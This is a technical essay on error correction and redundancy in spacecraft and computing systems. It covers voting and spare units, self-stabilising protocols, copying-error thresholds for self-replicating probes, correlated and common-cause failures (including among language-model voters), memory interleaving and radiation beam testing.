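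A simplified calculation shows why the designers divided the Saturn computer into modules. If a computer has a 0.63 chance of survival, tripling it and voting only on the final output raises that chance to 0.69. Dividing the same computer into seven equally reliable modules, tripling each one and voting after each raises it to 0.92, because two failures cause an error only when they occur in different copies of the same module. The Saturn computer voted on about 13 outputs from each module, so its voting was divided even more finely. In 20,000 simulated missions, the estimated reliability of its logic was 0.9994.

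The division can't go on forever, because every voter adds parts and some parts have no backup. The Saturn computer's clock oscillator had no backup, but it had only five components, and the computer's designers considered a failure there negligible. Breuer and Carlan were less comfortable with this, and advised designers to respect Murphy's laws as well as statistical ones. They argued that every redundant system has some unprotected core, which designers can shrink but not eliminate.

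### The limit on spares

Voting keeps three units running all the time. A craft that is short of power may instead run one unit and keep the others switched off until they are needed. If the switch to a spare always succeeds, the system fails only if every unit fails. When each unit has a reliability of 0.9 (a 0.9 chance of working when needed), one spare raises the system's reliability to 0.99, two raise it to 0.999, and each further spare adds another nine.

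Real systems sometimes miss a failure, blame the wrong unit or bungle the switch. The probability that they get all of this right is the coverage, *c*. With unit reliability *r*, the first unit works with probability *r*. The system reaches a working first spare only if the first unit fails, the system handles that failure correctly and the spare works, which has probability (1 − *r*) × *c* × *r*. Each later spare multiplies the previous term by *c*(1 − *r*) again. With unlimited spares the terms add up to

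*r* / (1 − *c*(1 − *r*)).

For *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.95, this is 0.9 / 0.905, or about 0.9945.

| Spares | Reliability with perfect coverage | Reliability with coverage of 0.95 | Reliability with coverage of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.9855 | 0.9891 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9936 | 0.9979 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.9944 | 0.9988 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.9945 | 0.9989 |

Most of the shortfall comes from the first failure. The first unit fails in one mission out of ten, and in one in 20 of those cases the system doesn't detect the failure or can't switch to a spare, so one mission in 200 is lost before it uses any spare. At 0.95 coverage, a third spare raises the chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Two spares with 0.99 coverage are more reliable than any number with 0.95, so after the second spare an engineer would do better to use the weight and money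 to improve detection and switching. JPL's record of backups that failed to take over suggests that coverage below 1 is a realistic assumption.

Coverage is easier to achieve with voting, because a failed channel's output differs from that of the other two. Breuer and Carlan put the coverage of such designs at almost 100 percent. Some systems combine the two methods by running three voting units and replacing any that is outvoted with a spare. With three voting units and two spares, each with a reliability of 0.9, the system has a reliability of 0.9995 if the voter and switches are perfect, compared with 0.972 for three voting units alone.

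JPL's STAR (self-test and repair) computer relied mainly on spares. It detected arithmetic errors by attaching to each number a check value based on the remainder after division by 15. Remainders add up in the same way as the numbers, so the computer could check a sum without doing it twice. When a check failed, STAR reran the program from an earlier point, and if the error kept coming back, it replaced the unit. A failure in the monitor that made these decisions would have done the most damage, so the designers protected it with voting copies and its own spares.

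### Returning to normal from any state

Codes, votes and spares all depend on detecting that something is wrong. In 1974 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described systems that can recover without detecting errors. He called a system self-stabilising if, from any state, it returns to correct behaviour in a finite number of steps and then behaves correctly until the next disturbance.

One of his examples can be adapted to three onboard computers, A, B and C, that share a radio transmitter. Exactly one should have the turn to use it at any time. Each computer stores a number from 0 to 3 and can read one neighbour's number. The rules are:

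- A has the turn when its number equals C's. When it finishes, it adds 1 to its number, going from 3 back to 0.
- B has the turn when its number differs from A's. When it finishes, it copies A's number.
- C has the turn when its number differs from B's. When it finishes, it copies B's number.

If all three numbers are 0, only A has the turn. A finishes and changes its number to 1, which gives the turn to B. B copies the 1, which gives the turn to C. When C copies it, the turn goes back to A.

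Now suppose a burst of radiation leaves the numbers at 1, 3 and 1. By the rules, all three computers have the turn. If A finishes first, the numbers become 2, 3 and 1, and B and C still have the turn. If C finishes next, they become 2, 3 and 3, and only B has the turn. From then on, the turn passes around as it should. Other starting numbers and other orders lead to the same result. Only A can introduce a new number, and since there are more numbers than computers, A eventually reaches one that neither of the others has. Once B and C have copied that number, all three agree.

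None of the computers detected an error. B can't determine whether the system is in a correct state, because it reads only its own number and A's. Correcting errors without detecting them is useful on a machine nobody can reach, because the designers don't have to foresee which errors will occur. Memory protected only by a Hamming code lacks this property, because after a false repair all the checks pass and the wrong value stays.

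The method has drawbacks. While the system is settling, two computers may transmit at once, and some devices cannot tolerate even one such mistake. If the numbers controlled thrusters instead of a radio, the craft might burn fuel it needed before the computers recovered. The programs also need protected storage, even though the numbers do not, because the rules they contain must survive. Finally, if new errors keep arriving before the system has settled, it may never work correctly for long.

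### Machines that copy themselves

Error correction is a different problem for a machine that builds copies of itself, because each copy can pass its errors on to the next. Nobody has built a self-copying space probe, but biologists have studied inherited copying errors for decades. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in the 1970s that natural selection can preserve a genetic message only if the copying is accurate enough. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann define this limit, the error threshold, as the mutation rate below which selection and mutation reach a balance and above which the population suffers an "error catastrophe".

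The simplest version follows from a short calculation. A message has *L* symbols, and each is copied wrongly with probability *u*, independently of the rest. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − *u*)^*L*, which is very close to *e*^(−*uL*) when *u* is small. Suppose correct messages multiply *s* times as fast as faulty ones, and ignore the rare errors that happen to restore a faulty message. The correct ones can hold their place only if *s* × *e*^(−*uL*) is greater than 1, which means

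*u* < ln(*s*) / *L*.

For a billion symbols and a twofold advantage, the limit is 0.693 divided by a billion, or about 7 errors per 10 billion symbols. At this limit, half of the copies are perfect, and the twofold advantage just makes up for the other half. At 5 errors per 10 billion, 61 percent of copies are perfect, and correct messages settle at about a fifth of the population. At 10 errors per 10 billion, 37 percent are perfect, and the share of correct messages shrinks by at least a quarter in each generation until almost none are left.

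Altenberg (2019), in *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*, quotes Eigen and Peter Schuster's conclusion that beyond the threshold the stored information will "disintegrate irreversibly". The formula assumes that one message has an advantage and all the others are equally poor. The threshold is well established for that case, and Berger and Cerf (2024) give a new proof of it. With other patterns of advantage, the limit needn't fall in proportion to the length of the message.

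The threshold also depends on correct copies outcompeting faulty ones. An engineer might not want probes to compete. If correct copies have no advantage, *s* is 1, its logarithm is 0, and no error rate above zero is low enough to preserve the information forever. The tolerable error rate then depends on the number of generations. To keep 99 percent of lineages free of errors for 23 generations, the same billion symbols would need an error rate of about 4 per 10 trillion.

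### Would self-copying probes wear out?

In *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?*, Kowald (2015) used a related idea to explain why astronomers have found no alien machines in the solar system. A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that flies to another star, mines an asteroid, and builds copies of itself that fly on to other stars. Even at modest speeds, such probes could spread through the galaxy in a few million years, but Kowald proposed that they would degrade before they got far.

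He argues that the probes' machinery can deteriorate "without a single bit being changed" in their computers. A slightly inaccurate cutting tool makes slightly inaccurate parts, which then go into the next generation's cutting tool. Living cells run the same risk, because ribosomes, which build proteins, are themselves partly made of proteins. In mathematical models of cells from the 1970s, if accuracy is below a critical level, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until production collapses. Above that level, the error rate settles at a stable value, as it normally does in living cells.

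Kowald illustrated the first outcome with a toy model. Each generation of probes keeps 95 percent of the function of the one before, and copying stops when function drops to 10 percent. The first copy takes 500 years to build, and later ones take longer as function declines. With stars 5 light-years apart and probes that travel at 1 percent of the speed of light, the first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. The expansion stops at 225 light-years, after 45 generations.

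The model shows what happens if errors accumulate, but not that they must, because it includes no way to recover lost function. Even partial correction can change the outcome. Suppose each generation adds a new deviation of 5 percent to its parts. If it inherits all of its parent's deviation, the total reaches 50 percent after ten generations and continues to grow. If it compares its parts with the blueprint and removes half of the deviation it inherited, the total never exceeds 10 percent.

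Kowald accepts that a probe could avoid the catastrophe, but argues that nobody would pay for such a probe. Extra accuracy requires more inspection equipment and more rejected parts, which slow down copying, while the benefit comes from distant stars thousands of years after the builders have died. He concludes that the best design will always fall below the critical accuracy. His argument depends on this economic step, which he supports with a sketched curve, not measured costs. To explain the absence of probes, the step would also have to hold for every civilisation that ever built them.

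### The reply from coding theory

Many engineers argue that a probe's blueprint is digital data, so error-correcting codes can make it as reliable as required. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, by Ellery and Eiben, proposes using such codes to keep self-copying factories on the Moon from evolving out of control. It cites the standard for spacecraft radio links, which puts one code inside another. The outer code adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols anywhere in the block. Designers can add more layers, and according to Ellery and Eiben, the resources needed grow only linearly while the error rate falls exponentially. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) adds that coding is the only safeguard from the earlier proposal that would also suit an interstellar probe, because such a probe couldn't depend on supplies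 that its makers could cut off.

The code used in ordinary 72-bit memory words adds an eighth to the size of the data. Suppose a probe copies a blueprint of a billion bits and gets one bit in a million wrong, which is over a thousand times the error threshold. Without the code, every copy would contain about 1,000 errors. With it, the blueprint fills 15.6 million words, and the computer corrects every word that has a single error. About one copy in 25 contains a word with two errors, which the computer detects and copies again from the original. Only words with three or more errors can leave errors in the copy, and the chance of such a word anywhere in the blueprint is about one in a million per copy.

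In *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (Ellery, 2024), the blueprint has to stay accurate for only 23 generations for probes to spread throughout the galaxy. That seems low if probes move only to neighbouring stars. At Kowald's 5 light-years per step, crossing 100,000 light-years would take 20,000 generations. Even then, if copying errors are independent, the 72-bit code would leave only about a 2 percent chance of an undetected error along a single line of descent, and a second layer of coding would make that chance negligible.

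This doesn't fully answer Kowald, whose probes fail even though their blueprints are intact. In a comment on the spaceflight website Centauri Dreams, a reader argues that manufacturing flaws aren't inherited, just as a parent's injury isn't passed on to a child. That holds if each generation can measure its parts against something that doesn't drift, such as a wavelength of light. It fails if the probe checks its parts with gauges that its imperfect parent made, because a code can guarantee that the blueprint still specifies a shaft 20 millimetres wide, but not that the gauge measures the shaft correctly.

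Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), by the metallurgist Peter Marinko, argues that living things copy themselves easily because they can accept a huge number of failed offspring and take millions of years. A probe has to build a specified machine to specified tolerances within decades. Cells therefore show that copying can go on indefinitely, but not that a probe could do it within those limits.

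In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman applied the coding argument to whether an advanced AI system could keep the same goals for a very long time. They argue that digital error correction could keep the information that specifies those goals intact for millions or even billions of years. The arithmetic for the blueprint supports their claim about storage, provided that something keeps repairing the copies and no single event destroys them all.

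Whether stable storage keeps a system's goals stable depends on how the system works. If the goals are stored in a separate file that the rest of the system consults, protecting that file does much to keep them stable. If they are spread through the same network that the system changes as it learns, its behaviour could drift even if every copy is perfect, much as Kowald's probes wear out with their blueprints intact. The system could compare later versions with an archived original, but it would need a reliable test of whether two versions have the same goals, which a checksum can't provide.

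## Theory: correcting errors that cluster or share a cause

The calculations for memory, voting computers and spares multiplied the chance of one error by the chance of another. That works if errors arrive at a constant rate and parts fail independently. But radiation comes in storms, different programmers find the same problems hard, and one broken power supply can stop every computer attached to it. These make errors coincide more often than the multiplication predicts, even if the total number of errors stays the same.

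### Why the average rate is not enough

With a code that corrects one error per word, the number of words lost to double errors grows with the square of the upset rate, λ. If the rate changes from day to day, the yearly total depends on the average of λ², which is larger than the square of the average λ.

To see how much larger, write the rate at any moment as *m* + *d*, where *m* is the average rate and *d* is the current departure from it. Then

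λ² = *m*² + 2*md* + *d*².

Over a long period *d* averages to zero, so the middle term disappears. The average of *d*² is the variance, the standard measure of how much a quantity varies. This leaves

average of λ² = *m*² + variance.

A steady rate has no variance, so *m*² alone gives the right answer. Any variation makes double errors more common.

Suppose radiation storms take up 1 percent of the time, and the upset rate during a storm is 50 times the yearly average. Storms then cause half of the year's upsets, since 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. The other half fall in the remaining 99 percent of the time, at about 0.505 times the average rate. With the average rate as the unit, the average of the square is

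0.01 × 50² + 0.99 × 0.505² = 25 + 0.25 = 25.25.

Double errors are therefore about 25 times as common as they would be if the same number of upsets arrived at a steady rate over the year.

The scrubbing example described a memory of 100 million words with 7,200 upsets a day and an hourly scrub. That memory would lose about four words a year if upsets came at a steady rate, but with the storms it loses about 98.

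| Conditions | Days a year | Upsets a year | Uncorrectable words a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rate all year | 365 | 2.6 million | 3.9 |
| Storms | 3.65 | 1.3 million | 97 |
| Between storms | 361.35 | 1.3 million | 1.0 |

Between storms, this memory performs four times better than the steady-rate calculation predicts, so an engineer who checked the prediction against only a few quiet months in orbit would conclude that the design had spare margin.

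The steady-rate calculation overstates the protection of a stronger code much more. A code that corrects two errors per word fails at the third, so its failure rate is proportional to the average of λ³, which these storms multiply by 1,250. If the extra check bits are ignored, such a code would lose a word about once in 260,000 years at the steady rate and once in 210 years with the storms, which is still far better than the weaker code.

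### Inputs that are hard for every program

To guard against programming mistakes, separate teams can write several programs to the same specification, and the computer can take the majority result. Engineers call this N-version programming. However, all the programs may fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived a formula for how often to expect this, and it has the same form as the storm formula.

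Eckhardt and Lee imagined the population of programs that different teams might write. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. If two teams work without contact, the chance that both their programs fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Over all the inputs the system receives, the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ², which is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

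They illustrated this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26 percent of tosses, compared with 25 percent if they were independent. This happens even though neither coin affects the other. Similarly, programs written by two people who never meet can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

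Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of how difficulty varies between inputs, so they assumed a distribution that seemed reasonable. In it, 98.98 percent of inputs cause no program to fail. Each of the rest causes between 1 and 10 percent of programs to fail, and harder inputs are rarer. An average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Two programs fail together on about 6 inputs in a million, roughly 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

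With this distribution, a majority vote among five programs fails about a hundred times less often than a single program. The independence formula predicts an improvement of more than 100,000 times. A designer would need 17 programs to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, rather than the five that the independence formula gives.

Adding programs can even make a majority vote more likely to fail. On an input that 60 percent of programs get wrong, one program fails with probability 0.6, a majority vote of three with probability 0.65, and a majority vote of nine with probability 0.73. Inputs that more than half of all programs get wrong therefore set a minimum failure rate, however many programs vote. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, this minimum is 5 failures per million inputs. In another, seven programs are more reliable than any other number. But if no input is one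 that more than half of the programs get wrong, a majority vote is on average at least as reliable as a single program.

These results are averages over all the sets of programs that teams might have written. Two particular programs could never fail on the same input. Keeping the teams apart doesn't guarantee such a pair, and engineers can't tell from the separation whether they have one.

### One cause that stops every channel

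For hardware, engineers often use a simpler description called the beta-factor model. In this model, a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that stop every channel at once, such as the loss of a shared power supply, and the rest are independent.

Suppose each channel fails with probability 0.01 during a mission and β is 5 percent. The shared causes then have probability 0.0005, and each channel fails independently with probability *p* = 0.0095. Three voting channels fail if a shared cause strikes or if at least two of them fail independently. Ignoring the tiny chance that both happen, the probability is

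0.0005 + 3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 0.0005 + 0.00027 = 0.00077.

With five channels, at least three must fail independently to cause a system failure, so the independent part falls to 0.0000085, while the shared part stays at 0.0005. The table gives failures per million missions for several values of β.

| Voting channels | β = 0 (independent) | β = 1 percent | β = 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
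| 3 | 298 | 392 | 769 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 110 | 508 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 100 | 500 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100 | 500 |

Going from three channels to five cuts system failures about thirtyfold if the channels fail independently, but only about 1.5-fold if 5 percent of each channel's failures have a shared cause (a β of 5 percent). Three channels with a β of 1 percent are more reliable than any number with a β of 5 percent. Once a system has three channels, a designer can therefore gain more by removing a shared cause than by adding two more channels.

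More reliable parts don't solve the problem either. NASA engineers mapped how a unit's failure rate and the beta factor (β) together determine the failure probability of a launch-vehicle system that needs only one of its two units. With units that fail 1 percent of the time and a β of 5 percent, shared causes account for about 85 percent of the system's failures. If the units become ten times as reliable and β stays the same, the system's failure probability falls about twelvefold, compared with a hundredfold if the units failed independently. With the more reliable units, shared causes account for 98 percent of the system's failures.

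The model's main weakness is its assumption that a shared cause disables either every unit or none. A short circuit might disable two computers and leave the others running, which would defeat a voting system with three computers but not one with five. Nuclear engineers, who have long records of such events, now mostly use models with more parameters. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the alpha-factor and multiple-Greek-letter models as the predominant ones in risk assessments of commercial plants. These models can assign separate probabilities to causes that disable two units, three units and so on, but estimating each extra parameter requires data.

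### How many votes a correlated group is worth

Some shared conditions only make errors more likely. Heat, for example, may slightly raise the error rate of every computer in a box. Statisticians describe the resulting dependence between errors with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide.

If each of *n* votes is wrong with probability *p*, and every pair has correlation ρ, the share of wrong votes has a variance of

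(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

For independent votes, only the first factor would be there. The group's share of wrong votes therefore varies as much as that of a smaller group of independent voters, whose size is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Votes with correlated errors count as a smaller number of independent votes, called the effective number. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, nine votes count as five, and Aksu (2026) calculates in *Odds Law* that a thousand count as only about ten. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many votes are added.

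The formula describes how much the share of wrong votes varies, but a majority vote is wrong only when that share exceeds one half. The formula therefore doesn't imply that a thousand such voters are as accurate as ten independent ones. Aksu proves that the majority of a very large group is wrong exactly as often as shared conditions push its members' accuracy below one half.

Two imaginary groups with the same correlation can therefore perform very differently. Members of both are right 80 percent of the time on average. In group A, shared conditions make every member 90 percent accurate half of the time and 70 percent accurate the other half. In group B, the members are 82.5 percent accurate in 16 cases out of 17 and 40 percent accurate in the other one. The correlation is 0.0625 in both, so by the formula neither group is ever worth more than 16 independent votes. Sixteen independent voters,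 with a coin toss to settle ties, would be wrong about 0.4 percent of the time. A large enough group A is almost never wrong, because its members stay above 50 percent accuracy in both conditions, while group B is wrong about 5.9 percent of the time however large it is.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derived a floor for a more gradual kind of shared difficulty. They were studying groups of language models that answer the same question. In their model, each voter has a hidden score, made up partly of a component common to all the voters and partly of its own random noise, and it errs when the score falls below a threshold. If each voter is wrong with probability ε, the error probability of an endlessly large group approaches

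Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Here ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between the errors, so it can't go into the effective-votes formula. With voters that are wrong 20 percent of the time and a ρ of 0.5, the floor is 11.7 percent. No other way of combining the votes would do better.

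This floor is above zero for any positive correlation because a normal distribution always leaves some chance of conditions bad enough to make most voters wrong. Group A has no floor because its conditions never get that bad. Both kinds of model may fit observations from ordinary conditions, even though they predict different limits on what a large group can achieve.

Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that a verdict is right. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates error rates for nine voters, representing AI agents that may rely on the same faulty evidence. Each voter is normally wrong 20 percent of the time, and the majority is then wrong in 1.96 percent of cases. If a shared failure raises each voter's error rate to 80 percent in one case out of ten, the majority is wrong in 11.57 percent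 of all cases. If the failure raises it to 90 percent in those cases, unanimous verdicts are wrong 24 percent of the time, about twice as often as verdicts overall.

This affects which verdicts to send to a separate checker that can review only some of them. In Krishnamaneni and Kurni's example with the 90 percent error rate, the checker is wrong 2 percent of the time and can review about a quarter of the cases. Checking the closest votes leaves an error rate of 9.98 percent, which is worse than the 9.41 percent from choosing cases at random. Checking unanimous verdicts first is the best policy and leaves an error rate of 6.73 percent.

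### Spreading a burst over several words

Scrubbing can help in a storm that lasts for hours, but not when one particle flips four neighbouring memory cells at once. For that, designers use interleaving, which stores neighbouring bits of the same word in cells some distance apart.

Suppose the memory holds four seven-bit words, A to D, each with its own Hamming code, and a particle flips cells 3 to 6.

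| Layout | Cells 1–2 | Cells 3–6 (flipped) | Cells 7–10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word after another | A1 A2 | **A3 A4 A5 A6** | A7 B1 B2 B3 | Four errors in word A, which the code can't correct |
| Interleaved | A1 B1 | **C1 D1 A2 B2** | C2 D2 A3 B3 | One error in each word, and the code corrects all four |

If word A holds the imaginary satellite's heater setting of 5 degrees, a false repair in the first layout leaves the setting at 11 degrees. In the interleaved layout, the same particle does no lasting harm, although the memory has the same number of check bits.

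Interleaving four words protects against a burst of up to four adjacent bits. A fifth flipped bit would be the second error in one of the words, so the designer needs to know how wide bursts can be. Interleaving doesn't reduce the number of upsets, so a storm that raises the upset rate across the whole memory still produces more double errors.

Radio engineers interleave code words in time. The transmitter sends the symbols of several code words in turn, so a short interruption removes only a few symbols from each word and the code can restore them. Interleaving adds delay, because the receiver has to collect the whole block before it can decode any of it.

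### Separation and different designs

Physical separation lowers the beta factor. If designers put the computers in separate boxes, with separate power lines and cable routes, a short circuit or a small meteoroid is more likely to disable only one. But separation adds weight, and it doesn't protect against causes that reach every part of a craft. A solar storm upsets computers at both ends of a small satellite, and a mistaken command from Earth may go to every computer.

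Identical computers also share their design faults wherever they are, so using different designs can help where adding more copies can't. If methods 1 and 2 have failure rates θ₁ and θ₂ that vary from input to input, the chance that both fail is the product of their average rates plus the covariance, which measures whether the two rates rise and fall together. If both methods are the same, the covariance is a variance, which can't be negative. Different methods can have a negative covariance, and they then fail together less often than independent ones would.

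For example, a lander might measure its height by radar or by camera. The radar is wrong 1.8 percent of the time over steep ground and 0.2 percent over flat ground. The camera's error rates are reversed, because flat ground gives it few features to track. If half of the terrain is steep, each method is wrong 1 percent of the time on average, and independent failures would coincide 100 times per million readings. If errors are independent only within each type of terrain, two radar units fail together 164 times per million readings, while a radar and a camera fail together 36 times.

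The benefit of using several methods depends on their having different weaknesses, and engineers may not know whether they do. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, write that there is clear evidence that using different designs improves reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much. They add that a particular system remains hard to evaluate because its designs can't be assumed to fail independently.

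*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. For example, if every team uses the same test cases, the remaining mistakes will tend to be on inputs that those tests missed. Each version then has fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may coincide with mistakes in the other versions.

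### Scrubbing and spares for the worst period

In the storm example, scrubbing every 2.4 minutes would bring the yearly loss back to about four words. Nearly all of those losses would still come during storms, at about one per storm day. If the craft has to work through a storm, perhaps because it's landing, the engineer needs to set the interval from the storm rate. Making a storm day as safe as an average day was supposed to be would require a scrub every 1.4 seconds, which means processing about 70 million words a second.

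A craft doesn't need to scrub that fast all year. This memory has about 2.5 upsets a minute between storms and 250 during one, so a computer that counts its corrections can detect a storm within minutes and scrub faster until it passes. A false alarm would use only some extra power and memory time. But the computer still has to be fast enough to scrub at the storm rate and have enough power to do so during the storm.

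Permanent failures can cluster too, because parts that were new at launch age together. The number of spares should therefore depend on the hazard rate and how it changes with age. Suppose a craft needs one pump but has two, both running from launch, with an average life of ten years.

| Hazard rate | Both pumps failed by year 5 | Both pumps failed by year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 15 percent | 60 percent |
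| Rising in proportion to age | 3 percent | 69 percent |

The pumps have the same average life in both rows. An engineer who assumes a constant hazard for pumps that wear out will carry too many spares on a five-year mission and too few on a fifteen-year one. Keeping the second pump switched off prevents wear from running, but not deterioration with age, such as a seal drying out. When the hazard falls over time, as is typical of parts with manufacturing defects, failures come early, so the spare has to be ready soon after launch. Engineers estimate these patterns from the failure times of earlier units.

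### Planning for causes that nobody has measured

An engineer can object that all of this requires numbers that nobody has before launch. Shared causes may produce most system failures and still be too rare to show up in tests. If 5 percent of channel failures are shared, there is a 36 percent chance that the first 20 recorded failures will include no shared ones. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent are shared, engineers would need records of 59 failures, none of them shared. Few spacecraft designs fly often enough to provide that many.

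Engineers can instead borrow estimates from other industries, but these may not transfer. *Common Cause Failure Modeling* (Stott, Britton and colleagues) questions the use of generic factors from nuclear plants for aerospace systems. Those factors come from pooled plant records, and the models that use them make assumptions about how plants test their equipment during operation. A space probe on a ten-year flight may have no comparable testing programme.

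Uncertainty about a failure rate has the same mathematical effect as variation in it. Suppose engineers think there is a 90 percent chance that a batch of units fails 0.1 percent of the time, and a 10 percent chance that a hidden defect makes it fail 9.1 percent of the time. The average is 1 percent. But if both computers come from that batch, the chance that both fail is 8.3 times the square of the average, even if their failures are independent once the quality of the batch is known. A calculation that uses only the average therefore underestimates the risk.

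Designers can set bounds, the worst conditions the craft must survive, and then show by analysis or testing that it survives anything within them. A specification might require the memory to withstand any burst of errors in four adjacent bits and three days at 50 times the average upset rate, and the computers to keep working after the loss of any one box. JPL's rule that a craft must last two weeks in safe mode is such a bound, since it applies whatever caused the safe mode.

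Engineers can also use bounds instead of estimates in the voting calculation. If each of three channels fails 1 percent of the time and nothing is known about how their failures coincide, the majority could fail as often as 1.5 percent of the time, which is worse than a single channel. This worst case occurs when failures always come in pairs. If engineers can justify the beta-factor model and a β of no more than 10 percent, the majority fails at most 0.12 percent of the time, about one-eighth as often as a single channel.

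Setting a bound still takes judgement about rare events, and a craft can meet conditions worse than its designers specified. A higher bound adds weight, uses more power or costs more money, so projects have a reason to choose a low one. But reviewers can dispute a written bound more easily than an assumption of independence hidden in a formula. Operators can also compare the bound with telemetry from the craft. If the memory corrects 100 times its average number of upsets in a day, they know that conditions exceed the specification, and they can postpone a risky manoeuvre if there is still time to send the command.

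## Experiments that inject errors into hardware and neural networks

Engineers can measure some of these numbers before launch by causing errors on purpose. They can put a working chip in a particle beam, which produces real upsets much faster than space does. They can also flip chosen bits in a running program and see what happens to the result.

### Testing a chip in a particle beam

In a beam test, engineers use an accelerator to fire protons or heavier ions at a chip while the chip runs a program whose correct output they already know. They record the fluence, the number of particles that cross each square centimetre, and count the errors. Dividing errors by fluence gives the cross-section, the area of an imaginary target that a particle would have to hit to cause an error. If a billion protons per square centimetre cause five errors, the cross-section is five billionths of a square centimetre.

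Multiplying the cross-section by the fluence expected in orbit gives the expected number of errors. If 100 million similar protons per square centimetre hit this chip each month in orbit, it should have an error about every two months. But the cross-section depends on the particle's type and energy, and space contains a mixture of particles, so a thorough forecast combines results from several beams.

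The rate at which the beam delivers particles can also distort the forecast. Suppose upsets arrive 1,000 times as fast as in orbit while the computer scrubs its memory at the normal interval. Double errors grow with the square of the upset rate, so they will be 1,000 times as common per particle as in orbit. An engineer who scaled their number down in proportion to the dose would think the memory far worse than it is.

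### Clusters of flipped cells

To decide how many words to interleave, engineers measure how many neighbouring cells one particle can flip. They need the chip's physical layout for this, because cells with consecutive addresses may not be neighbours. They also have to read the memory before too many unrelated flips accumulate, because some will land in neighbouring cells by chance. In a memory of 10 million cells, 1,000 random flips would produce about 0.4 neighbouring pairs, and 10,000 would produce about 40.

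*Multiple Cell Upset Cross-Section Uncertainty in Nanoscale Memories* (2015) reports how many cells single heavy ions flipped in a memory chip made with 90-nanometre technology, with cells of about 0.8 square micrometres. Researchers exposed the chip to several kinds of ion and matched the address of each flip to its physical position. The average number of cells flipped per ion rose roughly in proportion to the energy the ion deposited along its track. Identical ions still flipped different numbers of cells, probably because the energy each one loses in the chip varies by chance. If so, a better experiment would not remove this variation.

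Researchers use different formulas for how often clusters of each size occur. *Multiple Cell Upset Partitioning for Simulation of Soft Error Rates* (2017) found that a Poisson-type formula, in which the chance of a cluster falls quickly with its size, fitted measurements from commercial memories well. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) describes measured clusters as mostly single flips, with a long tail of larger clusters that grows as chips shrink and as particles arrive at shallower angles. Its simulations assume a power law, in which the chance of a cluster of *m* bits is proportional to 1/*m*^2.2, up to 256 bits.

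The choice of curve matters a lot for wide clusters. The table compares that power law to a simple Poisson curve with the same share of single flips.

| Bits flipped by one particle | Power law | Poisson curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 33 percent | 33 percent |
| 5 or more | 9 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 9 or more | 4 percent | 0.00002 percent |

Interleaving four words would fail against one strike in 11 under the power law and one in 500 under the Poisson curve. Interleaving eight words would roughly halve the failures under the power law and nearly eliminate them under the Poisson curve. A beam test with 1,000 recorded strikes could easily distinguish the two curves, but only for the particles in that beam. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2016) simulated stacked memory chips in *Heavy Ion Induced SEU Sensitivity Evaluation of 3D Integrated SRAMs* and found that the share of upsets involving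 several cells rose from 17 to 33 percent when the ions deposited 39 percent more energy.

The share of strikes that flip several bits can determine which protection is better. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* compares a network designed to tolerate errors with an ordinary memory code that corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. On one measure, the network did 1.16 times as well as the code when 33 percent of strikes flipped several bits, as the paper assumed, but only 0.75 times as well when 10 percent did. The paper concludes that its assumption did not drive the result, which seems inconsistent with the figure at 10 percent.

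### Google's AI chips in a proton beam

Google's Project Suncatcher aims to run AI on fleets of solar-powered satellites. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary data-centre chip could survive radiation in space. They put a Trillium TPU, one of Google's AI processors, and its host server in a 67-million-electronvolt proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The TPU ran at full power with its heatsinks on, so the beam had to enter from below, through the chassis, a smaller heatsink and the circuit board. Those layers slowed the protons by varying amounts, so the chip received a range of energies.

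With shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, a satellite in the planned orbit would absorb a radiation dose of about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. At its strongest setting, the beam delivered more than that in a minute.

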